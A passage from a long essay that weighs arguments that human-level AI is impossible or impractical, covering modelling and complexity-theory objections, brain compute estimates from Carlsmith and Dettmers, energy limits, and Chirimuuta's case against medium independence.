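Simon accepts for the sake of argument that some systems cannot be adequately modelled, but objects that the argument uses "cope" in two senses. If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the markets and other people, then people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so a sensible traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, then people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too. The second and third premises are not both true in either sense.

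Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument fails in this form, but reply that it is Simon's argument, not theirs. In their view, people have evolved to deal with an endless variety of changing situations, such as looking after young children in a playground or answering a heckler with a joke, and no machine can do this. These are better examples than the weather because people are good at them, but this does not show that people do them by some means other than computation. Simon says he finds it hard to name an intellectual ability that computation could not support at least as well as any alternative anyone can describe. This challenges sceptics to name one, but does not prove that none exists, since an ability may depend on a process that nobody has yet described.

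His Emulation Argument comes closer to the simulation premise:

1. Nobody can adequately model certain complex systems on a computer.
2. The brain is one of those systems.
3. If nobody can adequately model the brain, nobody can emulate it closely enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If nobody can emulate the brain that closely, the brain is not a computer.
5. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

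Simon again accepts the premise about complex systems and, for the sake of argument, that the brain is one. He asks whether the goal is to emulate one particular brain or any brain with human-level intelligence.

### Must a model predict one particular brain?

A model can generate realistic hurricanes even though nobody can predict more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. Simon argues that the same applies to brains. Perhaps nobody could build a copy of him that would make every choice he would, especially in hard decisions with little information, but this would not prevent someone from building a system of the same general kind and level of intelligence.

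He adds that artificial networks are just as hard to copy from the outside. Without a network's exact weights, small errors in a copy can change a few critical decisions and lead to large differences later, but nobody concludes from this that the network is doing something other than computing.

Chaos makes the distinction sharper. In a passage of the book that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith write that even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". In a chaotic system a small initial error δ(0) grows roughly as

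$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where λ measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate, until the error is as large as the system allows. An error that doubled every second could grow by a factor of about 10^18 in a minute. This would put an end to any hope of predicting somebody's exact words.

But if the brain is chaotic, two copies of the same living brain would also diverge, even if the only difference between them were one ion slightly out of place. After a while the two people would be thinking different thoughts, and neither would be any less intelligent. So divergence alone does not destroy intelligence, and a model that diverges from its original might still stay within the range of things that intelligent people think and do. Rapaport makes a similar point when he writes that there is no "generic brain" but there is a range of human-level intelligence, and that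 AGI only has to get within it.

A poor brain model might settle into activity more like a seizure than a thought, just as a poor climate model can produce weather that no planet like Earth would have. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, and they cite intoxication and psychiatric illness as cases in which a partial disturbance does great harm. These cases show that some details matter a great deal, but people also reason tolerably well after a bad night's sleep or three cups of coffee, so the brain can tolerate many other changes. Only experiments can show which details a model can change and still produce intelligent behaviour.

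Rapaport's criticism goes too far when he reads Landgrebe and Smith as demanding a perfect emulation. Their definition of an adequate model allows errors that don't affect its purpose. They have replied that their argument doesn't require perfection, and that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem. This claim about modelling is much stronger than the claim that brains are unpredictable, and it needs different evidence. Chaos could explain why nobody can predict a given parrot's next move without giving any reason to think that a machine could not be as clever as a parrot.

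Simon compares the situation with the drum machines of the 1980s. The SP-1200, a well-known model, forced its beats onto a coarse rhythmic grid and could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. A critic who denied that it was music would have had to show that the missing nuances were essential to music, and not just to that drummer's style. Simon claims only that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a computer cannot reproduce the essentials of intelligence, not that he has shown it can.

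### An unsolved problem or an impossible one

Rapaport's better objection is that the evidence offered for a mathematical impossibility supports only a practical one. He distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from the "Logical Cannot", the claim that no mathematics ever could.

Turing's halting problem is a standard example of how to prove that no method can perform a task, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task is to write a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, a programmer could use it to write another program that uses the tester to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no such tester can exist.

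Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof. He also quotes phrases from their book that suggest the weaker claim, such as "any existing form of mathematics" and "any known type of mathematical model". Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will invent new types of model, but say that leaders in the field have ruled out a revolution of the necessary size, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus.

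In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think that the human mind is capable" of creating mathematics that could model complex systems as wholes, even with the help of computers. They may be right, but this is a judgement about human ability that nobody has derived from the mathematics of ergodicity. Their comparison with a perpetual motion machine is therefore misleading, because no law rules out a better model of the brain in the way that well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

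Rapaport's objection has limits too. A claim that lacks a proof may still be true, and a permanent practical obstacle would be enough to keep engineers from simulating a brain. They might then have to build intelligence in some other way. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

### Learning from perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues accept much that Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour. They even assume that an engineer could obtain faultless samples of this behaviour. But they claim that finding a suitable algorithm from those samples would take far too long.

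"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, *b*. The examples contain no errors or biases, and Dr. Ingenia can use any method of machine learning, including methods nobody has yet invented. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves roughly as people do.

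"Roughly" is very generous. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the formal condition:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a remark would be human-like, a random reply succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do better than that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success meets the same kind of lower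 limit.

If even this is out of reach, real human-level AI would seem hopeless. To show that it is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, a standard technique for proving that one problem is at least as hard as another. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program, no longer than a given limit, predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.

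Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour. If a short perfect program exists, her method should find a program that clearly beats chance, and if none exists, no program it produces can do so. She can tell which case she is in by testing the result on fresh samples. Any fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and computer scientists already have reason to think that no method can.

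The argument relies on an assumption about computational complexity. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of a "yes" can be checked fast, even if the proof is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The best known methods for NP-hard problems generally take exponential time in the worst case. A problem of size 100 might need 2^100 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

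Almost all experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments of this type also rely on a related assumption, NP ⊄ BPP, which means that even fast methods that make random choices and occasional mistakes cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption matters because learning from random samples involves chance.

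Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They regard today's systems as "decoys" whose performance cannot scale up. They say this is consistent with their view that thought is computation, because something can be possible in principle but hopeless in practice, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on flying pigs as an example.

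### Whose behaviour is it?

In a 2024 critique, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts the assumptions about complexity for the sake of argument but points out that the symbol 𝒟 stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, 𝒟 is the distribution of what people do in various situations. In the proof, 𝒟 can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction needs this freedom because the strings and labels of a Perfect-vs-Chance problem may have nothing to do with people.

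The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this broad kind, which was already well known. It leaves open whether a fast method can learn the one distribution that matters here, human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares concluding that none can to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of its general type are NP-hard. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is hard in general, but easy if each of its clauses has only two terms.

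He points out that every step of the proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. Yet researchers trained a network to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixels, so it must contain an error.

Van Rooij and colleagues place only one restriction on the distribution. A fast program must be able to sample from it, and Guerzhoy reports that they consider this important. The restriction fits their assumption that human behaviour comes from a computation, but it is far too loose to single out human behaviour. It allows distributions in which people habitually speak ungrammatical gibberish, and others in which they answer every question with the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible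 to reverse. Real behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves.

A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes some of these unlearnable cases, since a person can work through an encryption procedure. Guerzhoy replies that people have so little working memory that they would need pen and paper, and that the written steps might make the procedure easy to learn. If someone uses a secret key and keeps it out of the data, no learner will predict the result. This failure matters little, because other people could not predict the result either and are not considered less intelligent for it.

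Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No method is best for every possible problem, but a method can suit a particular one very well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to the structure of natural images. Likewise, evolution has given children brains that learn language readily, so a child learning to talk does not start blank and choose among all possible distributions. Guerzhoy concedes that engineers may never find a bias that works as well for general intelligence, but argues that nobody has proved they cannot.

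Van Rooij and colleagues also presented their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, arguing that a real engineer would have worse data and knowledge than Dr. Ingenia. The mismatch over 𝒟 undermines this claim too. They made their problem easier by granting perfect data, but may have made it much harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, so the real problem could be easier than theirs.

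The objection has held up better than the claim made for the theorem. The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published a version of the critique in 2026, and in his taxonomy of the same year Guerzhoy repeats that van Rooij and colleagues proved a different statement from the one they announced. He also argues from evolution that if physical processes produced human beings, and if producing anything with human language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the assumption that P does not equal NP than to believe in such a fluke.

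This addition is weaker than his original objection. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so it was not solving Dr. Ingenia's problem. Complexity theory also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution had to produce brains of only one modest size. This point about complexity theory also counts against van Rooij and colleagues, because one cannot forecast the next few decades from a result about growth without also knowing the size of the problem and the speed of the machines.

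Even a sound proof would leave some routes to superintelligence open. AI-by-Learning is the task of learning to imitate people from examples of their behaviour. A machine that learned mathematics by trying out proofs and checking them would not be imitating people, and its best answers might be ones that no human would give.

### Claims that the brain's physics is not computable

Some sceptics make the bolder claim that no computer could calculate what the brain does even if scientists knew everything about it. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based their arguments for this on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent system of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. They held that people can see that the statement is true, and so cannot themselves be systems of this type. But the statement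 is true only if the rules are consistent, and it is doubtful that people can always tell whether they are. Simon adds that even if Lucas and Penrose were right, people might still use ordinary computation to deal with the everyday world.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, collapse in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites this mechanism in its case against computational theories of mind. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such states would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds in warm, wet tissue before contact with their surroundings destroyed them, while neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to act. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and arrived at 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds,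 which is still shorter than that. Even longer-lived states would not make the process non-computable, because a computer can calculate ordinary quantum mechanics, if very slowly. Penrose's argument requires a new, non-computable law of physics, and nobody has found one.

In their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*, Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue instead that the electromagnetic fields generated by active neurons process information in a continuous, analogue way that no digital machine can reproduce. Tegmark's estimate does not affect this proposal, since such fields do not need delicate quantum states. But a digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity as finely as its user likes, and brain tissue is noisy, so beyond a certain point extra precision would describe only the noise. To show that the approximation must fail, Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to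 identify a difference that neurons can use but that is too small for any computer to represent.

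## Slow living synapses and fast electronic circuits

Even if a computer could reproduce human thought in principle, doing so might be impractical. Some sceptics accept that neurons are slower than electronic circuits, but argue that living tissue more than makes up for this by rebuilding itself as it works and using very little energy. Judging this argument requires an estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does, and the best-known estimates differ by a factor of a million.

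### How many steps in half a second

A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the resulting limit at 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. Few neurons fire nearly that fast, but authors disagree about the usual rate. In a 2015 blog post arguing that superhuman AI was unlikely this century, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers wrote that most neurons fire about 50 to 1,000 times a second, and reported that Kurzweil had used a rate of 200. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, favours an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which he notes is lower than many other authors assume.

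A signal takes roughly 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross a chemical synapse. It travels along axons at speeds from about half a metre a second in thin, bare fibres to about 100 metres a second in thick, insulated ones. Computer processors typically run at a few billion clock cycles a second, and signals in the optical fibres between them travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, about two million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons.

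Suppose someone recognises a friend's face in half a second. At Kurzweil's rate a neuron fires every 5 milliseconds, so a signal can pass through a chain of about

$$0.5\ \text{s} \times 200\ \text{per second} = 100$$

neurons in that time. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through

$$0.5\ \text{s} \times (2 \times 10^9)\ \text{per second} = 10^9$$

cycles, ten million times as many. Even neurons firing at their physical limit would manage only 500 to 1,000 steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded from sums like these that the brain must recognise things in about a hundred steps, and must therefore do an enormous amount of work in each one.

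A neuron does far more in one step than a circuit does in one cycle. A circuit might add two numbers, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses as billions of other neurons do the same. Computers also work in parallel, but when a job is split across many machines, the machines spend much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, faced this problem when they simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A message takes 1.07 microseconds per hop through its network, so it can make about 467,000 hops in half a second, still thousands of times the brain's hundred steps. But the average message about spikes was 357 bytes, so sending each one separately would have used only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore grouped the messages together. They had time to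 do this because real axons are slow. A simulated spike took about 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the computer could deliver it early and keep calculating.

Electronic circuits are faster than synapses. If engineers could build a machine that did as much useful work in each step as a brain does, it could think much faster than a person.

### Circuits that stay fixed and synapses that do not

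Sceptics answer that a synapse does something no transistor can. Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, criticises futurologists for counting how many transistors would match the brain's neurons, when each neuron handles information in vastly more complex ways than a transistor. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, announced in 2024, each have 208 billion transistors, more than twice the number of neurons in a human brain, but nobody considers one equal to a brain for that reason.

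Much of the difference is that chemical reactions can change a synapse, while a transistor stays as it was manufactured. Dettmers describes how the chemical messenger glutamate can open a receptor that lets calcium into the receiving neuron. The calcium sets off a chain of protein reactions that leads the cell to add receptors at the synapse, so later signals have a stronger effect. Other reactions switch on genes, and the cell makes new proteins that may enlarge a synapse, remove it or help build another. Some of these changes take minutes or hours.

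The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* concludes from this contrast that AI is "a static network" and that a brain that could not rewire itself could not make creative leaps.

But synapses should be compared with a neural network's weights, not with the computer's circuits. The weights are numbers held in memory, and training changes them, so a network can learn even though the circuits are fixed, as the sceptics say. The same chip can run a network that plays chess and later one that translates French. A program can even remove a connection by setting its weight to zero, or add new units to the network.

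A better form of the objection is that most deployed models do not keep adjusting their weights in use, whereas a brain keeps adjusting its synapses. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of the text the model is working on, and the model can use it for the rest of the conversation, but the weights stay the same. Some products save notes for later conversations, and developers train new versions from time to time.

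Computer chips allow developers to keep training a model while people use it. Developers mostly avoid this because new training can damage old abilities, a model that keeps changing is hard to test, and a separate set of weights for every user would be expensive.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that a good deal of intelligence can run on connections formed years before, without continual rewiring. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, from both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could remember almost no new facts or events, yet his IQ stayed above average and he could hold a conversation. His brain did still change, since he could learn new movements with practice. But he could not have built up expertise in a new science, and a superintelligence would have to do that sort of thing better than anyone. A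 machine with frozen weights might manage by keeping good notes, or it might need some way of learning on the job that today's products lack.

Plasticity is a harder problem for people who want to simulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a minimal brain emulation only if it has full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

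The omission also greatly reduced memory use. Because the simulated synapses never changed, the program did not have to store them. Whenever a neuron fired, the program recalculated the targets and strengths of its synapses with a random-number formula that gave the same results every time. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Recalculating synapses this way would not work for a synapse that learns, because its strength depends on its history.

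### Two estimates a million times apart

Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Brains do not work this way, so any FLOP/s figure for the brain describes something about computers, such as how much computing power one would need to match what the brain does.

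Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any intellectual task a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on a method that adds up the computation needed to model ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and all other signalling.

If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses together receive between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each arrival:

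$$(10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{15}) \times (1\ \text{to}\ 100) = 10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

He gets the same range by allowing 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, for about 10^11 neurons, to compute whether each one fires. He thinks learning will probably fit within these limits too. Other kinds of signalling may matter to thought, but he thinks they will add little to the total because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

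As a check, Carlsmith looked at a job that computers already do. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. To scale this up to a whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does similar work and how far the network falls short of human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and they give totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina are much higher, up to 10^20. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

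In 2015, Dettmers estimated a lower bound of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain's computing power. He modelled each neuron as a convolutional network because dendrites can produce small spikes of their own before the whole neuron fires. Such networks, often used to recognise images, slide a small grid of weights (a filter) across their input. Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and in particular from its Purkinje cells, which number only about 100 million but have around 100,000 synapses each.

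The sizes he assigns to a Purkinje cell show how the number grows so large. The filter has 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 values, and the input has 100,000 × 5 = 500,000. Sliding one directly across the other takes about

$$50{,}000 \times 500{,}000 = 2.5 \times 10^{10}$$

multiplications. That makes 2.5 × 10^18 for all the Purkinje cells together, and a few hundred repetitions a second bring the total to around 10^21. Carlsmith's method applied to the same cells gives 10^13 synapses, at most one spike a second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, or no more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The two methods differ mainly in the work they assign to a synapse (250,000 multiplications at a time against 100 or fewer) and in how often they repeat it. Dettmers actually assumes fewer synapses in the whole brain than Carlsmith does.

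Dettmers's figure is the amount of computation needed for one way of modelling a neuron. To establish it as a lower bound, he would have to show that no model could do the job with less. He says that brain simulators use a method that needs much less computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution because engineers know how to train convolutional networks, whereas the less demanding simulations generally cannot learn. That is a sensible reason to prefer convolution, but it doesn't show that a machine would need it.

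Carlsmith's range has a weak point as well. Dettmers left out reactions among proteins, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and he expected them to raise the total greatly. Carlsmith's reply is that slow processes need few updates. But a great many slow processes could still be expensive. If each of 10^14 synapses had 100 chemical quantities that mattered, and a computer spent ten operations a second on each, the cost would be

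$$10^{14} \times 100 \times 10 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

which is already the top of his main range. Whether a model must follow 100 such quantities or can sum them up in one is a question for experiments on single cells.

### Newer figures

Both estimates are old, but no measurement has replaced them. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, within a published range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a unit of comparison, not as a claim that such a computer would reproduce a human mind. According to the paper, including the work of dendrites and slower chemical signals would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

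*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second, and 6.24 × 10^18 by another method. The range is the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 operations, and the maximum firing rate. With Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same calculation would give only about 10^13 to 10^15.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it to about 3 × 10^16 to allow for the brain's efficiency, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction. Because both figures are based on Carlsmith's, their agreement with his is weak evidence that any of them is right.

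Computers have meanwhile become much faster. At its theoretical peak LineShine performs about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 2,700 times Carlsmith's favoured figure but only about a four-hundredth of Dettmers's. If Carlsmith is right, raw speed stopped being the obstacle some time ago. (It was not one in 2020 either, when he pointed out that a billion-dollar supercomputer already exceeded his main range.)

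Memory may be a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor can supply that speed, but the memory required is several times what it holds. The human-scale model of Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes just to fit in memory, even though its synapses were static.

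Nor is it enough to run a finished system once. Someone has to train it or fit it to data, which means running it many times. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that simulating large networks spike by spike is now feasible, but too heavy for trying out many settings or matching a model to a particular person. A rough idea of the cost of learning comes from human life. A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s their brain has done the equivalent of

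$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations. *GATE* cites a figure of about 10^25 for training GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. At Dettmers's rate the same lifetime would come to 10^30. Evolution also prepared the brain to learn, and this sum leaves its contribution out, so even a developer with 10^24 operations to spend might have no idea what program to spend them on.

### What the brain's low power shows

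Chirimuuta quotes figures of about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, a ratio of about 118,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cluster can serve many users at once. A fairer comparison would use the power a computer needs to do one brain's work, but estimates of that differ.

Carlsmith's example of an ordinary processor was Nvidia's V100, which performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s and draws about 300 watts. Ten of them would reach 10^15 FLOP/s on 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. This is about 150 times the brain's power, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity costs 30 cents an hour. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would take ten million V100s and 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, which lowers both power requirements but leaves the second a million times the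 first.

In a forum comment signed tim_dettmers, Dettmers writes that the brain's main advantage is density, and that it packs far more computation into a small space than silicon ever could because chips packed as tightly would overheat. A decade after his estimate, he still urged readers in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* to consider "the physical reality of computation". Density would be decisive if an intelligent machine had to fit inside a skull, but a data centre can spread out because its fast signals make up for the distance. A signal in even the fastest axons would take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and in that time a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres.

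Physics also sets a limit on energy use. By a result called Landauer's principle, erasing one binary digit at temperature *T* uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. On a budget of 20 watts at body temperature, a perfect machine could therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{kT \ln 2} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

digits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases digits. Carlsmith calculates that a perfect computer on the brain's budget could perform about 10^21 simple 8-bit operations a second, or about 10^19 with multipliers designed as they are today.

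Dettmers's "lower bound" is already at the first of these ceilings, even without the chemistry he left out. Either the brain is close to the most efficient machine that physics allows, or it doesn't do anything much like computer arithmetic, and the arithmetic is an inefficient way to imitate it. We can't determine which from the limit alone, because a process that erases few digits can avoid it. Chirimuuta develops the second possibility.

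### Conrad's trade-off and Chirimuuta's argument

Chirimuuta builds on work by Michael Conrad, who in 1989 compared brains with programmable computers. A programmable machine has to do what its program specifies, whatever the quirks of its parts. If those quirks affected the result, changing the program would mean changing the hardware too. Engineers therefore make each transistor count as either 0 or 1 and prevent its other properties from affecting the result. This makes the machine easy to reprogram but leaves most of the material's capabilities unused.

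Chirimuuta illustrates the waste with a person signalling by moving one arm. In a digital code, the arm is either up or down and carries one binary digit. If the code used angles instead, and an onlooker could reliably tell 16 of them apart, each position would carry log₂ 16 = 4 binary digits. The angle code is harder to read correctly and harder to transfer to something that doesn't bend like an arm, such as a candle. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, she adds that computers also use energy to stop unused properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat does not disturb the calculation.

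Chirimuuta thinks engineers can learn little from philosophers' common claim that computation is medium-independent, and she proposes a stricter idea. She calls a system *practically* medium-independent only if people could feasibly run a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and that description accounts for everything the system has been found able to do. By "feasibly" she means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of human resources. For example, a mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one large and fast enough.

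She then argues that the brain fails this test. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Large nervous systems also help animals to survive. Evolution therefore favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of the materials they already had. Cells used their existing chemistry to carry information, and mostly kept electrical spikes, which use a lot of energy, for fast messages over long distances. If the fine details of living cells made no difference to thought, all their capacity to carry information would be wasted, and she thinks a brain like that could not have evolved.

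She argues that artificial neural networks are simple enough to run but reproduce only some of the brain's abilities, because they leave out the chemistry. In her view, a model that included every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but no digital computer could feasibly run it for a whole brain. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible, and that the only feasible route to it is probably to engineer living tissue, which is far beyond present technology.

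### The defence of medium independence

*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes the view Chirimuuta opposes as common in the philosophy of mind. The paper contrasts computation with digestion, which depends on the materials involved. A stomach has to act on food, whereas the steps of a calculation are the same in ink or in silicon.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that thinking is computation and is therefore medium-independent. According to Chirimuuta, Piccinini argues that spikes themselves are medium-independent and also cites the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system. If an artificial network can do some of what the visual cortex does, at least part of the cortex's work does not depend on living cells.

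Chirimuuta answers that spikes are closely tied to chemistry, because the effect of the molecules released at a synapse depends on their shape and on the proteins they fit. The philosopher Zoe Drayson thinks this kind of objection misses the point. She accepts that the properties of brain tissue affect *how* a brain computes, just as the properties of silicon affect how a laptop does. But she argues that a computation is a formal procedure that doesn't specify the material that carries it out.

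Part of the disagreement is about what "medium independence" means. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, points out that the term can refer to an abstract mathematical object or to a description of a physical thing that leaves out some of its details. Sums are medium independent in the first sense. A wiring diagram of a brain leaves out details, but that alone doesn't show that the brain could work without them. Maley (2022), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that Piccinini's theory of computing mechanisms fails because it relies on medium independence.

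Even if Drayson is entirely right, that wouldn't necessarily make a digital brain any more practical. Chirimuuta grants for the sake of argument that the brain carries out a formal procedure, but replies that this is of little use if another version would need "a data centre the size of Asia". But she would need figures to show that the brain's dependence on chemistry implies a machine of that size.

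### Thrift does not say how much

The argument from evolution makes it plausible that brains use a great many properties of living cells, but it does not establish whether copying the brain's work on other hardware would take 150 times the power or a trillion times. Evolution was limited to about 20 watts, and a company could easily afford a solution that would use far too much energy for an animal. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has yet made the necessary estimate for a circuit that includes chemical signalling, and suggests it for further work.

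A detail that the brain uses may also have a simple effect. Thousands of calcium ions entering a dendrite might matter only through their concentration, in which case a model can replace them with one number. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much they can leave out, and she cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Carlsmith suspects that even simple models may be more than is needed, because neurons are noisy and many do overlapping work.

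Her conclusion is also limited to human-like AGI, which by her definition must have consciousness and understanding and must work by approximating the brain's own algorithms. The necessity premise is therefore part of her definition, and she does not argue that every highly intelligent machine must work this way. Her test for practical medium independence requires all of the brain's known cognitive abilities, which is more than a superintelligence would need, since a machine could outperform the best humans without learning from as few examples as they do.

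Her argument therefore leaves room for a superintelligence of the "alien" kind. She does not rule out that artificial networks already process information in an alien way, and warns only against assuming that this captures the essence of human intelligence.

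## Experiments on the complexity of single nerve cells

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends largely on how much of each neuron's inner workings a model can leave out. Neuroscientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have studied this by training artificial neural networks to imitate detailed simulations of single neurons. They found that a neuron is much more complicated than a switch. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether any computer could simulate 86 billion such cells.

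### Dendrites and NMDA receptors

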